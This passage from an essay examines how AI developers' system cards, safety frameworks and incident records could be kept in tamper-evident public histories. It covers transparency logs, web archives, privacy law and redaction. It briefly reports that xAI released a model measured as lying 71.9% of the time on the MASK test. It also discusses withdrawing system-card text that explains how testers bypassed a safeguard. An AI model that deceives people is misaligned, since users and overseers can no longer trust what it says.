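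| Reader | Check the proof, and keep it with the file | An altered or unlogged file passes as genuine |
| Monitor | Read every new entry and compare it with the publisher's site | A suspicious change stays in the log and nobody notices |

Operators can also mislead monitors more subtly by repeatedly giving them an old checkpoint, which hides the newest entries. Valsorda's first version did not detect this, but a fix of about 15 lines now checks how recent the witnesses' countersignatures are. This is possible because the specification *tlog cosignature* includes the time of signing in each countersignature.

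For AI documents, the weakest part of the scheme is relying on readers to check the log. Laurie and colleagues designed certificate logs so that browsers would eventually refuse any certificate without a log entry, which gives issuers a strong reason to log their certificates. Browsers open PDFs whether or not they are logged, and very few people would check a proof by hand before reading a system card. Unless a law, a large customer or an industry agreement made logging a condition of something developers want, developers could ignore the log when it was inconvenient.

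Advocates can reply that only a few people need to check. One monitor that downloads every major developer's documents each day would find a mismatch within a day or so, and newspapers would report it. This seems right for the best-known companies, because they know people are watching. The argument is less convincing for small developers and obscure records, where the log would do the most good but a monitor is least likely to look.

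### Hash chains, blockchains and witnessed logs

A publisher can get some of these benefits without a tree by using a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before it, as in the linked receipts of 1991. Bayer and colleagues considered linear linking the most straightforward way to establish the exact order of entries in something like a laboratory notebook. A chain is enough for a document with a dozen versions.

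In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 AI agent actions at ten positions to test which changes a hash chain would miss. The chain exposed edits and deletions at nine positions but not at the final entry, because no later hash depended on it. Adding Merkle trees exposed changes to the final entry too. Neither method exposed any of the ten forks, in which two histories shared a common beginning, because each history was internally consistent. When the system also posted its root hashes to a public blockchain, it detected all ten forks.

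A blockchain serves the same purpose as Surety's newspaper advertisement, since everyone who looks sees the same hash. It can also be cheap. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work on a test network and projected that each posting would cost about $6.89 on Ethereum's main network and about a quarter of a cent on a cheaper network built on top of it. At those rates, a developer that posted one root a day would pay about $2,500 a year on the main network or 84 cents a year on the cheaper one. The projection assumes particular fees and an Ethereum price of $2,500, and both change a lot.

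They argue that a blockchain is the only option for parties who haven't agreed in advance on whom to trust. That is an advantage when two companies dispute what an agent did. It matters less for system cards, because a developer can announce its log and witnesses before any dispute begins. A verifier who uses a blockchain still has to know which account belongs to the developer, and someone still has to supply the document. The comparison also lists the log operator as the party that users of a transparency log must trust, which is fair for a log without witnesses but too harsh for one with them. They compared the alternatives without building them.

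| Design | Largest proof for one entry in a million | Defence against split views | What readers depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | About 32 megabytes | None of its own | People comparing the latest hash |
| Tree with blockchain anchor | About 640 bytes | Everyone sees the same posted root | The blockchain keeps running, and the account is the right one |
| Witnessed log | About 640 bytes | Honest witnesses refuse to sign a second history | Enough witnesses are honest |

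A witnessed log looks like the best fit for public AI documents because its proofs are small, it has no fees tied to a currency's price, and it works even if the developer is dishonest. A developer could also post the log's checkpoints to a blockchain for extra safety. *Witnessing Sigstore's transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* describes this combination for a log of software signatures.

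### The tools available in 2026

Most of the necessary software exists. The newer logs are *tile-based*, meaning they store the tree as ordinary files, each containing a block of hashes, that any web server can deliver. Valsorda used Tessera, a tile-based library from Google, to add the log, privacy protections and witnessing to the directory in fewer than 500 lines of code. A developer with a competent web team could do the same for its system cards within a few weeks.

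Valsorda got witnesses by submitting the log's details to the Witness Network, an open list that public witnesses read automatically. The witnesses charge nothing, but some are still for testing. The Google team behind Tessera runs development witnesses that, according to Transparency.dev, "should not be relied upon for any reason". IPng Networks makes a firmer commitment in *Certificate Transparency*, to support its testing witness until December 2029. A log of safety documents meant to last for decades would need witnesses with similar or longer commitments, probably including some run by universities, libraries or regulators.

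The cryptography will also become outdated. IPng Networks already publishes witness keys for ML-DSA, a signature method meant to resist quantum computers, alongside conventional keys. In 1992, Bayer and colleagues described how to keep old evidence valid through such a change. Before the old method fails, the keeper uses the new one to time-stamp the document and its old certificate together. Time-stamping the certificate alone isn't enough, because someone who later learned to make two documents with the same old hash could substitute one for the other. An operator that stores only hashes therefore needs someone else to keep the documents.

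Two existing projects log signatures. Sigstore, which open-source programmers use to sign software, records signatures in a public log called Rekor, and its method would work equally well for a PDF. Sigsum logs signed hashes, and an early design document gives its goal as detecting unwanted use of a signing key. If a thief stole an AI developer's key and signed a fake system card, the developer could find the signature in the log.

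The IETF's work on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) is closer to a general standard. An issuer signs a statement about a product, a transparency service logs it, and the issuer gets back a receipt that it can attach to the document. The architecture covers statements signed by a single issuer about "supply chain commodities". A system card fits well because it is one company's statement about a product, but an incident record written by a database's editors fits less neatly.

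SCITT is only partly finished. The draft *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2025) became RFC 9943. *SCITT Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), which describes the web interface through which different companies' software would use a SCITT service, was still a draft when it was revised in May 2026. An August 2026 proposal by Mih (2026) defines checkpoints and witnesses for logs that feed into SCITT, but it is one person's draft. A developer starting now would do better to use the tile-based tools and add SCITT receipts later.

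### Most AI research concerns agents' actions

Most work from 2025 and 2026 on tamper-evident AI records covers what AI agents do, with little on what companies publish. *Agent Flight Recorder* logs the commands that an agent runs and any human approval. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) logs agents' actions on a person's own computer, with inclusion proofs of 448 bytes at 10,000 entries. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) describes fixed-size records for settings such as clinical trials. These systems have to handle many private events quickly, whereas a system card is public from the start and may change 20 times in its life.

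Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, studied when a system may truthfully tell its user that a record exists. Waiting until each record was safely on disk cut the prototype's throughput from about 27,000 requests a second to about 240. That slowdown may be a problem for operators of agents, but a publisher would not notice it. A developer can therefore wait for the log's receipt, with the witnesses' signatures, before it puts a new version online. If it publishes first and logs later, it could change the published version before logging it.

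### What the proofs cannot show

An inclusion proof doesn't show that a document is true, and Crosby and Wallach accepted from the start that a malicious user could insert garbage. If a developer reports that its model refused 98% of dangerous requests when the real figure was 89%, the proof would still help an investigator, because the developer couldn't later deny having published the false figure.

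A log also can't show that the publisher entered everything, so a version withdrawn after two days can still go unrecorded. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder protects the events it receives but doesn't guarantee that it receives them all. A developer could partly address this by signing every document and declaring that it has published nothing official outside the log. A reader who had saved a signed but unlogged file could then prove the omission. If the file were also unsigned, it would again be the reader's word against the company's.

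A valid proof also doesn't mean that a document is current. The proof for version 3 of a system card remains valid after version 8 appears, so someone could present the old version as the latest. Monitors can prevent this confusion by reading the whole log, which is easy when the log is small. For larger logs, Valsorda and others are working on *verifiable indexes*, which would let a reader check that a list of versions is complete without downloading the whole log. Valsorda expected them to be ready for real use before the end of 2026.

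Haber and Stornetta warned that a time-stamp is generally evidence only that nobody backdated the document. Suppose a developer says that it finished a risk assessment before it released a model on June 1. A log entry from May 28, countersigned by witnesses, shows that the file existed by then. If the only entry is from August, outsiders can't tell from the log whether the developer wrote the file before or after the release.

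The same limit applies to everything published before the first entry. If a developer starts a log in 2027 and enters all its system cards since 2023, the log will prove that those files existed in 2027, but not that they match what the public saw when they were first released. For those earlier years, readers depend on copies outsiders made at the time.

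## The case for independent archives and watchdogs

Anyone can already save a public web page without the developer's permission, so some people think libraries, researchers and watchdogs should keep the version history themselves rather than wait for developers to start a log. These outsiders gain nothing by hiding a company's edits. A company that changes "we will" to "we aim to" can alter every copy on its own servers, but not a copy held by a library.

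Outsiders have other motives, though. A campaign group may make a harmless edit sound sinister, and a business that sells alerts does better when there are more changes to report. These motives are less of a problem than a publisher's motive to hide changes, because readers can judge an edit for themselves when an outsider publishes both versions.

### How page monitoring works

Most watchdogs use software that visits the same pages again and again. ConductAtlas' *How the archive is captured and verified* describes how one policy-tracking service does this. The process has four steps:

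1. Capture. Once a day, a program downloads every document on a list and stores the raw file with the time and a SHA-256 hash. Some pages assemble their text only when a browser opens them, so the program uses a *headless browser*, which loads pages normally but has no window.
2. Extraction. If the hash differs from the last one, the program separates the text from the surrounding code.
3. Comparison. The program compares the old and new texts sentence by sentence.
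4. Triage. A person or an AI model decides whether the change matters.

ConductAtlas uses Anthropic's Claude models to help rate the severity of changes as high, medium or low. It also tracks Anthropic, so Claude helps rate changes made by its own developer. Readers can check the ratings because ConductAtlas shows the text before and after each change.

### The main tools

The Wayback Machine, the largest web archive, holds more than a trillion web pages saved since 1996 by the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library. It doesn't classify changes, so readers choose two dates and compare the captures themselves. Anyone can request an immediate capture of a page. The archive's coverage is uneven. The Internet Archive cites a Pew Research Center finding that 38% of web pages from 2013 were gone a decade later, and its data scientist found that the Wayback Machine had preserved only about 15% of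 otherwise vanished pages.

Eric Price, Greg Price and Jennifer 8. Lee built NewsDiffs in 2012 to track edits to news stories. The software repeatedly downloaded articles from outlets such as *The New York Times*, CNN and the BBC, and showed the versions side by side, leaving readers to decide which edits were important. Researchers have since used similar methods to measure how often outlets change their stories.

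Watchtower has a much narrower subject. The Midas Project, a nonprofit critic of the AI industry, uses it to track when AI companies change or violate their safety policies. Its staff write an analysis of each case. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher groups several of these cases by whether the company evaded, ignored or changed its rules.

Software that only compares texts would have missed some of the cases. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the threshold didn't apply because the model was for coding. The text of the framework hadn't changed, so a person had to notice that the release contradicted it.

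A monitor can also miss a new document at a new address. Gallagher reports that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect, to satisfy the law. Gallagher considers it much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy. Software that watched only the older policy would not have detected the new framework.

ConductAtlas covers far more companies in less depth. It tracks policy documents from roughly 350 platforms and earns its money from subscriptions. ConductAtlas states that it never deletes or alters a record after capture, but its *About* page doesn't name an owner, so readers don't know who is making that promise. The site's *AI governance observatory* lists 59 AI platforms. In October 2026, its latest entries mostly concerned privacy policies and terms of service, and monitoring of Google DeepMind was still "pending".

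### Gaps between captures

An archive's chance of catching a short-lived edit depends on how often it captures the page. Suppose captures are *T* hours apart and someone reverses an edit after *d* hours, where *d* is less than *T*. If the edit starts at a random time, the chance of catching it is *d*/*T*. A daily archive therefore has a 25% chance of catching a six-hour edit, an archive that captures the page twice a day has a 50% chance, and an hourly archive would always catch it.

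Someone who knows an archive's schedule can time a brief edit to fall between captures. ConductAtlas states that most of its captures run at about 06:00 UTC, although its records from August and September 2026 show captures just after midnight. Random capture times would make such edits harder to time and require almost no extra resources.

An edit that a company reverses within six hours will usually mislead few people, except on release day, when many journalists read a system card and write about it within hours. An archive that first captures the card the next morning may miss the version they read.

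Long gaps between captures also make it hard to date a change. If the Wayback Machine captured a safety framework on March 1 and June 1, and the two versions differ, the company could have changed the text on any day in between. Irregular captures can still be valuable, and outsiders have already used archive snapshots to recover earlier figures for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### Too many trivial changes

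Web pages often change for reasons unrelated to their main text. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) records that on July 12 the page lost its title and gained a loading indicator. On August 11, ConductAtlas (2026) logged another change to the same page because OpenAI had swapped a featured article. On August 21, ConductAtlas recorded that the title had disappeared from the top of the GPT-5 system card page.

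The September 9 entry for the GPT-5.5 system card page recorded changes only to the title and the "keep reading" links. ConductAtlas compares texts partly to filter out changes like these, but it missed them here. In the entry's summary, ConductAtlas also reported that OpenAI had removed three links, when one of them had only moved down the list.

A more serious problem is that the GPT-5.5 page is only nine sentences long and links to the system card, a separate document. If OpenAI changed a test result in the card, the page and its hash could stay the same. A monitor needs to follow the link and save the card too. This would also reduce noise, because a PDF doesn't have a changing list of recommended articles.

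The volume of changes makes triage hard. ConductAtlas's *Preparedness Framework (Updated April 15, 2025)* reports 27 changes by OpenAI in one 30-day period in mid-2026. ConductAtlas's *Policy Drift Analysis* lists only six changes of high or medium severity in about seven months of monitoring. If that 30-day period was typical, about one change in 30 was rated medium severity or higher.

Hiding low-severity changes can hide edits that a safety researcher would want to see. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Safety Standards* (2026) records that OpenAI removed three sentences about safety testing and real-world feedback on May 24, and rates the change as low severity. That rating may be right, since the remaining text still covers evaluations and feedback. But ConductAtlas grades provisions by their effect on users, such as the rights they give up, and a weaker promise about testing doesn't take away any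 user's rights. A monitor for safety documents would do better to send a person every edit that changes a number, a threshold or a word like "will" or "must".

### News publishers' blocks on the Internet Archive

Archives also need access to the pages. Publishers can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, which download pages automatically, to stay away from some or all of a site. Compliance is voluntary, but some publishers also block crawlers by technical means.

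*More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026) reports that 241 of 1,167 news sites in one database disallowed at least one crawler associated with the Internet Archive in January 2026. About 80% of those 241 sites belonged to USA Today Co., a large American newspaper publisher. By May the count was 382 sites, 342 of them local. Some of the increase may reflect a wider search, since Deck and Tameez had added crawlers to their list and checked sites outside the database.

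A smaller figure from April is less reliable. Wired's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) reported that 23 major news sites were blocking a crawler called ia_archiverbot. But Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, told Deck and Tameez that it doesn't use that crawler. The 23 sites may have tried and failed to block the Wayback Machine.

Other restrictions are more effective. *The New York Times* began what Graham calls a "hard block" in late 2025, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*. *The Guardian* lets the crawler in, but Wired reported that the newspaper filters its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public interface. The archive may therefore hold copies that readers can't see.

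Some publishers have gone further and now disallow every crawler they haven't approved. Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, made this change in May 2026. By November, about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites had such a rule, including Reuters and *The Register* (Deck, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*). The *Journal*'s list of more than 60 approved bots includes three from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal with the paper's parent company. A new watchdog would have to ask for permission to crawl these sites, which independent archiving is supposed to avoid.

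The publishers are mainly concerned that AI companies will use archived articles as free training data. A *Times* spokesperson told reporters that AI companies were using its archived articles "to directly compete with us". Robert Hahn of *The Guardian* worried about the Internet Archive's API, which lets other software request its data automatically. The Next Web also cites a 2023 *Washington Post* analysis that found data from the Internet Archive in major AI training sets. But no publisher has confirmed to Deck and Tameez that an AI company took its articles from the Wayback Machine.

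Graham replied in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026) that the concerns were "understandable, but unfounded". The Internet Archive limits how fast anyone can download pages, watches for new kinds of scraping and is discussing technical solutions with publishers. These measures reasonably address fears about future scraping, but they can't undo any scraping AI companies have already done.

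### The effect on incident databases

The counts cover news sites, not AI companies' own pages, so the blocks affect incident records more than system cards. Incident records rely largely on news coverage, and a local paper may be the only outlet that reports a wrongful arrest or a deepfake at a school.

AIID keeps its own dated copies of articles, so it still has the evidence when a newspaper deletes a story, but it may no longer be able to show that its copy is accurate. Suppose a local paper reports that "the software misidentified" a man whom police then arrested. AIID's editors store the article, and the paper later changes the sentence to "officers misidentified" him. A Wayback Machine capture from the first week would show that the paper had edited the article. Without one, an outsider can't easily tell whether the paper edited the article or AIID's editors copied it wrongly.

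Databases that store only links are in a worse position, because the linked articles can change or disappear. New databases also have to reconstruct older incidents from whatever text is still online.

### How to make outside archives more reliable

Having several archives helps, because any one of them can go offline. CJR, a journalism magazine, reported in 2024 that hackers had stolen data on millions of the Internet Archive's users that year and that a separate attack had taken the site offline. Open Terms Archive offers some backup for AI companies' terms. Since November 11, 2025, it has checked 56 documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day from a server in Germany.

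Extra archives help most when they capture pages independently of one another. ConductAtlas sends readers to the Wayback Machine for an independent check on its records, so a company that blocked the Wayback Machine would weaken both archives. Comparing hashes is enough to check whether two copies of a PDF match, but two captures of a web page can have different hashes because a link or loading indicator changed, even when the main text is identical.

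People can also request a capture when a document first appears. A developer could do this for every system card, and an AIID editor for every new report. This would preserve the first version, which scheduled captures can easily miss. It would also supply the files themselves, which a transparency log of hashes doesn't store. The request may fail if the site blocks archives, and the editor would then need the publisher's permission or another way to save an independent copy.

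A legal right to archive safety documents would deal with access more directly. Many countries already require publishers to deposit copies of books in a national library. A legislature could likewise require AI developers to deposit each version of their safety documents, or at least to let archives copy them. Government agencies and other large customers could put the same requirement in their contracts. Unlike newspapers, which sell their articles, developers give these documents away, so they would have little commercial reason to object.

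Such a right would have to cover keeping copies as well as making them. The Internet Archive considers requests from site owners to exclude their pages, so a company that can't edit the archived copy might still get it taken down. Some of these requests are reasonable, so the rule would have to specify which ones an archive may refuse.

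## The case against permanent public histories

Opponents of permanent public histories start with takedown requests from people who have no public role and want their names removed from an account of something that happened to them. These opponents don't dispute that publishers sometimes hide changes, but they argue that a history from which nothing can be removed will hurt the people it names and, over time, lead companies and editors to publish less.

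### Victims and accused people

Many incident records concern private individuals, such as the target of a voice-cloning scam or a man police arrested after face recognition software picked the wrong photograph. AIID's editors try to limit these people's exposure. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to tag harmed people first as a class, such as "elderly scam victims", and to add a name only when it materially improves the record, even if a local news story has already published it. Editors have more reason to name someone who is central to the event or has chosen a public role, such as a plaintiff or a whistleblower. They may also tag a lawyer who signs and files a defective AI-assisted brief.

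This rule depends on judgement, and editors will sometimes get it wrong. Circumstances also change. A plaintiff who spoke to reporters at 25 may want privacy at 35. An ordinary database can delete the name, but a permanent history keeps it in the old version. A comparison tool makes this worse by highlighting what the editor deleted, so anyone who opens the comparison page can see whom the editors decided to protect.

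A permanent public history can also keep a false accusation public after the record is corrected. Suppose a record names a lawyer as the person who filed a brief full of invented citations, and a court later finds that a colleague filed it. Even after the correction, anyone can link to version 1, which names the wrong lawyer.

Defenders of version histories would add a banner to version 1 that links to the correction, and keep old versions out of search engines. This is a good remedy when the old text was false, but it does little for the scam victim, whom version 1 named accurately and whose name is just as visible with a banner above it.

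### Erasure and defamation in European law

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased, known as the "right to be forgotten". An organisation must erase the data "without undue delay" if, for example, it no longer needs the data for the original purpose.

The right to erasure has wide exceptions. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, lists several, including freedom of expression, archiving in the public interest, research, statistics and legal claims. An incident database could plausibly rely on some of these, and the GDPR may not cover AIID's American operator at all. But the exceptions apply only where keeping the data is necessary for the purpose. A researcher studying voice-cloning scams needs the date, the method and the loss,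 but hardly ever the victim's surname.

The closest court ruling is the European Court of Human Rights' *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023). In 1994 the Belgian newspaper *Le Soir* named a doctor, whom the judgment calls G., as the drunk driver in a crash that killed two people. A court gave him a suspended prison sentence in 2000, and he obtained formal rehabilitation in 2006. Two years later the newspaper put its archive online for free, and a search for his name brought up the article. He feared losing his patients or his job, but the newspaper refused to remove the article or his name. He sued, and the Belgian courts ordered the newspaper's publisher, Patrick Hurbain, to replace the name with the letter X.

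Hurbain argued that the order violated his freedom of expression, but he lost by 12 votes to 5, as Tomlinson (2023) reports in *Case law Strasbourg Hurbain v Belgium*. The judges nevertheless began from the principle that press archives should "remain authentic, reliable and complete". A publisher has to consider changing its archive only if the person concerned asks, and that person must substantiate a claim of serious harm. Courts must then choose the measure that protects the person while restricting the press least.

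The judges set out seven criteria for such cases:

1. the nature of the information
2. the time since the events and since publication
3. whether the information is still of interest
4. whether the person is well known, and how they have behaved since
5. the harm from keeping the information online
6. how easily people can find it
7. the effect on press freedom

Most of them favoured G. He was unknown to the public, 16 years had passed before his first request, and the article had no historical importance. Changing one name left the rest of the article intact, and the print edition still contained the original. Media Defence's *Judgment in Hurbain v Belgium* criticises the ruling on press-freedom grounds as an unnecessary extension of the right to be forgotten.

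Hurbain had also proposed adding a note updating the article. The Belgian courts rejected the proposal because the stigma would then continue indefinitely.

An earlier defamation case had the opposite outcome. Polish courts had found that a newspaper article about two lawyers rested on insufficient information and violated their rights, but refused to order the newspaper to remove the article from its website. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the refusal, holding that courts should not "engage in rewriting history" by removing every trace of a defamatory publication. It also took into account that the lawyers had not asked the newspaper to add a correction.

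A visible correction may therefore be enough for a false accusation, while a name accurately reported long ago may have to be removed. This means visible corrections may not resolve every disputed edit, and they help least when the privacy claim is strongest. They don't make old accusations legally safe either. The judges have held that a newspaper's duty to ensure accuracy may be stricter for its archive, where there is no urgency to publish, though they later tied this to cases in which someone disputes the article's accuracy.

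On the whole, *Hurbain* helps the defenders of version histories more than their opponents. It treats a complete archive as the default and allows a narrow change for a proven harm. A history that lets editors remove one name and leave everything else would fit that approach well, but one that permits no removals would not.

### Privacy regulators on records that nobody can delete

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, published draft advice on blockchains in April 2025 and adopted the final version on July 7, 2026. *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) states that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance". The EDPB also does not assume that an operator may keep data for as long as the blockchain exists. If the designers made no provision for deletion,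 the operator may have to delete the whole chain.

The regulators allow an exception for information that must stay public for the life of the chain. The purpose must justify keeping it public that long, and a formal assessment must show that the operator has dealt with the risks to the people concerned. A land registry might qualify, but publishing a scam victim's name seems unlikely to.

Blockchains that a single organisation controls for its own use fall partly outside the guidelines, and the EDPB doesn't discuss transparency logs like those used for web certificates. But an append-only log raises the same problem, so most of the advice applies to it too. The EDPB mainly recommends keeping personal data off the chain and storing there only something that can later prove the data existed.

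The EDPB is less clear about whether a hash is acceptable for this purpose. It describes hashes made with a secret key or a random value as a useful safeguard, but elsewhere advises against recording hashed personal data on a blockchain, because the data becomes difficult to correct or erase. On a cautious reading, an operator should log a hash only if the operator can later make it meaningless.

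### Removing a victim's name, step by step

Suppose AIID kept its version history in a transparency log, and version 1 of an incident description read, "On May 4, scammers reportedly used a cloned voice to persuade Edith Marlow to send them $9,000." (The case is invented.) Her family asks AIID to remove her name. The editors publish version 2, which says "an elderly woman" instead, and delete version 1.

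If the log contains a plain hash of version 1, someone may still be able to recover the name. Version 2 reveals the rest of the sentence, so a program can insert one name after another, compute the hash each time and stop when it matches the log. With 5,000 first names and 100,000 surnames, there are 500 million combinations, which a computer that tries a billion hashes a second would get through in half a second.

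The solution is a *salt*, a long random number that the software adds to the text before hashing it:

`entry = H(salt || text)`

The attacker can no longer confirm even a correct guess, such as "Edith Marlow", without also guessing the salt. A 256-bit salt has 2^256 possible values, far too many for any computer to try.

The whole removal then works like this:

1. When the editors publish version 1, the software generates a salt and computes the hash. It sends the log only the hash, the record number, the version number and the time. The text and the salt stay in AIID's ordinary database.
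2. While version 1 is public, readers can download the text and salt and check them against the log.
3. After the family's request, the editors publish version 2 and log it with a new salt.
4. They delete version 1's text and salt from the database, the backups and any snapshots that AIID still offers.
5. They log a tombstone: "Version 1, text withdrawn June 12 by the incident editors. Ground: name of a private harmed person."

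The old hash stays in the log as an unreadable number, so earlier checkpoints and proofs still work. The EDPB describes this outcome as a transaction that has lost its meaning but still lets people verify the rest of the chain.

In this simple version, once the text and salt are gone, nobody can check anything else in version 1, including whether the editors also changed the date or the developer. The software can avoid this by hashing each field, or even each sentence, with its own salt and combining the hashes into one entry. The editors then delete only the sentence with the name and that sentence's salt, and readers can still verify everything else. Ten salts would take up just 320 bytes.

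Marlow's name may also survive elsewhere in the database. If the editors tagged her by name, she has her own page in AIID's shared list of people and organisations. They should delete the tag rather than merge it into "elderly scam victims", because a merge leaves a redirect from the retired entry. Atherton and McGregor also forbid merging an individual with a class.

Removing the name from the news article attached to the record is harder, since their rules tell editors to preserve the article's complete text. The rules prohibit *silent* rewriting, so an editor could presumably mask the name and add a note. If the name stayed in the article, removing it from a 500-character description would achieve little, because the same page would lead readers to the name in the article's first paragraph.

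AIID also can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Anyone who saved version 1 and its salt in May can prove in July that AIID published the name. A researcher who saved a framework containing "we will" relies on the same ability to catch a company that later changes the wording. The EDPB advises keeping the salt confidential, but readers can't check the text without it. The editors could compromise by publishing the salts for every field except those that contain private names. Readers couldn't verify the victim's name, but few of them need to.

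### Editable blockchains

Some researchers have tried to solve the problem by making the blockchain editable. They replace the ordinary hash with a *chameleon hash*, which has a secret key called a trapdoor. For anyone without the trapdoor, it behaves like an ordinary hash. Someone with the trapdoor can change the text and find a new random number that keeps the hash the same, as *Redactable Blockchains* (2025) explains.

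A simple chameleon hash uses this formula, where *m* is the message written as a number, *r* is a random number stored with it, and *x* is the trapdoor:

`hash = g^m × h^r mod p, where h = g^x mod p`

If *p* = 23, *g* = 2 and *x* = 3, then *h* = 8. (Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.) For message 5 and random number 4, the hash is 2^5 × 8^4 mod 23 = 18. To change the message to 9, the holder of the trapdoor needs a new random number *r* such that 5 + 3×4 and 9 + 3*r* leave the same remainder when divided by 11, because powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps in this system. The answer is 10, and 2^9 × 8^10 mod 23 is again 18. Because the hash is the same, every later entry in the chain still fits.

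In this toy version, anyone who kept the old pair (5, 4) and sees the new pair (9, 10) can solve for the trapdoor and start making edits too. Practical systems need stronger variants that don't leak the trapdoor this way.

Even a perfect chameleon hash only moves the trust to whoever holds its secret key, called the trapdoor. *Redactable Blockchain Solutions for IoT* (2024) describes an early design from 2017 that gives the trapdoor to a central authority or splits it among a fixed group who must combine their shares. In a later design, the person who creates an entry sets a policy on who may edit it. But *Efficient and Fine-grained Redactable Blockchain Supporting Accountability and Updating Policies* (2022) points out that anyone who obtains the trapdoor under that policy can keep making edits, because the design cannot revoke it. *Accountable Fine-grained Blockchain Rewriting in the Permissionless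 Setting* (2021) describes an alternative without chameleon hashes, in which a minimum number of participants must take part in each rewrite.

Editing the chain doesn't reliably erase the data either. *GDPR-Compliant Use of Blockchain for Secure Usage Logs* (2021) notes that the network announces each edit as an update, so any participant can copy the old entry before applying the update. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Tension between the GDPR and Public Blockchain Systems* (2022) gives the same reason for doubting that such an edit counts as deletion under the GDPR.

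For system cards and safety frameworks, this design would be worse than an ordinary log. A company that held the trapdoor could change "we will" to "we aim to" in an old version, and every checkpoint a librarian had saved would still match. With salted hashes, the company can make the old text unreadable, which is all a legitimate removal requires, but can't replace it with different text.

### Text that would help an attacker

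Suppose a developer's system card describes how testers got past a safeguard, and a week later someone points out that the description is detailed enough to copy. The developer replaces the paragraph with a vaguer one, but if the first version stays at a permanent address, attackers can still read it. A marked-up comparison of the two versions would also help them find the useful part of a long document.

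A version history does not have to keep the paragraph permanently. If the log contains only salted hashes, the developer can delete the text and its salt, just as AIID would delete a name. But the public has more reason to care about this deletion than about a deleted name, because the paragraph might have shown that the safeguard was weak, which customers and officials would want to know.

A *sealed copy* partly solves this. Before deleting the public copy, the developer gives the original text and salt to a regulator or another trusted keeper. The keeper computes the hash and compares it with the log. If they match, the keeper knows that it has the text the developer originally logged. An investigator can read it later without anyone publishing it again. To prevent one careless or dishonest keeper from releasing the file, the developer could encrypt it and split the key among three keepers,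 so that any two can open it together but none can open it alone.

The keeper should store the sealed copy in a place that allows deletion, not in the public log. Putting the encrypted text in the log would give everyone a permanent copy, which they could decrypt if the key leaked or the encryption became breakable. The EDPB gives the same warning about encrypted personal data on blockchains.

Sealed copies can also become public through carelessness. *Le Soir* had a closed "master archive" as well as its public one, and its lawyer told the court that the newspaper had removed G.'s name from both. The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Hurbain v. Belgium* records that G. and the Belgian government disputed this, saying that the full article, with the name, was still accessible in late 2021, seven years after the appeal court's order.

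A signed statement of removal is a lighter alternative. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that records AI agents' actions and can attest that it removed a secret without revealing it. In a test, the system's repaired rules removed all 14 types of planted password or access key and left nine harmless lookalikes in place. Software can recognise access keys by their format, but it can't identify a dangerous paragraph in a system card nearly as easily, so a person would have to decide what to remove.

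The tombstone can itself help attackers, who could read "Section 6.3, withdrawn because it explains how to bypass a filter" and look for that section in outside archives. The developer can reduce this risk by giving only a general reason, such as "security", and adding the details once it has fixed the weakness. This precaution may not matter much for a leading model, since thousands of people will have downloaded the card on the first day. Withdrawal is most useful within hours of release, or for a card that few people have read.

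### Less text and vaguer promises

Critics can check whether a company has kept a promise to run a set of tests every three months. If every later change to that promise becomes a headline or an exhibit in a lawsuit, the company's lawyers will prefer vaguer wording, such as "we test regularly". Public lists of broken promises create the same incentive, because a company that made five firm commitments and dropped one can look worse than a company that made none.

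Visible histories may also discourage corrections. Suppose an employee discovers that a system card gives a refusal rate of 98% when the real figure was 96%. Fixing the error means a legal review, a log entry and perhaps a news story, while leaving it alone has no consequences unless somebody else notices. A volunteer editor at an incident database might also leave a doubtful date in place to avoid adding another public revision.

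These are mostly plausible predictions about how lawyers and press offices behave. Scientific publishing offers some evidence on whether people suffer for honestly correcting their mistakes. The judges in *Hurbain* accepted a related risk, that having to review old articles might lead newspapers to keep fewer reports online or leave out names, but they found no sign that the order had impaired *Le Soir*'s work in practice. That risk came from a duty to *change* the archive, so rules that make removal easy can discourage publishers, as can strict rules on permanence.

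Defenders reply that the large developers can no longer respond by publishing nothing, because the state laws require frameworks and transparency reports. They add that outsiders will keep copies whatever a company does, and a company with its own history can at least put its reasons next to the change. They also argue that much of the remaining harm depends on how people present the differences between versions. A changelog can separate corrections of fact from weakened commitments, and a table comparing companies can rank "never promised" below "promised and later changed" so that a company doesn't look better for having promised nothing.

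Lawmakers could help too, for example by preventing plaintiffs from using a correction as proof that the original error was deliberate, provided the correction was prompt and clearly labelled. A grace period for corrections in the first days after release would be more dangerous, since that is when most journalists read a system card. A company could instead announce several small early corrections in one notice while keeping each version.

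None of this fully addresses vagueness. A log can show that a company weakened a promise, but not that it decided against making a stronger one. This is the opponents' best argument about company documents. The most practical response is for laws and large customers to specify what a framework must contain, including numbers and dates.

### Abuse of the record

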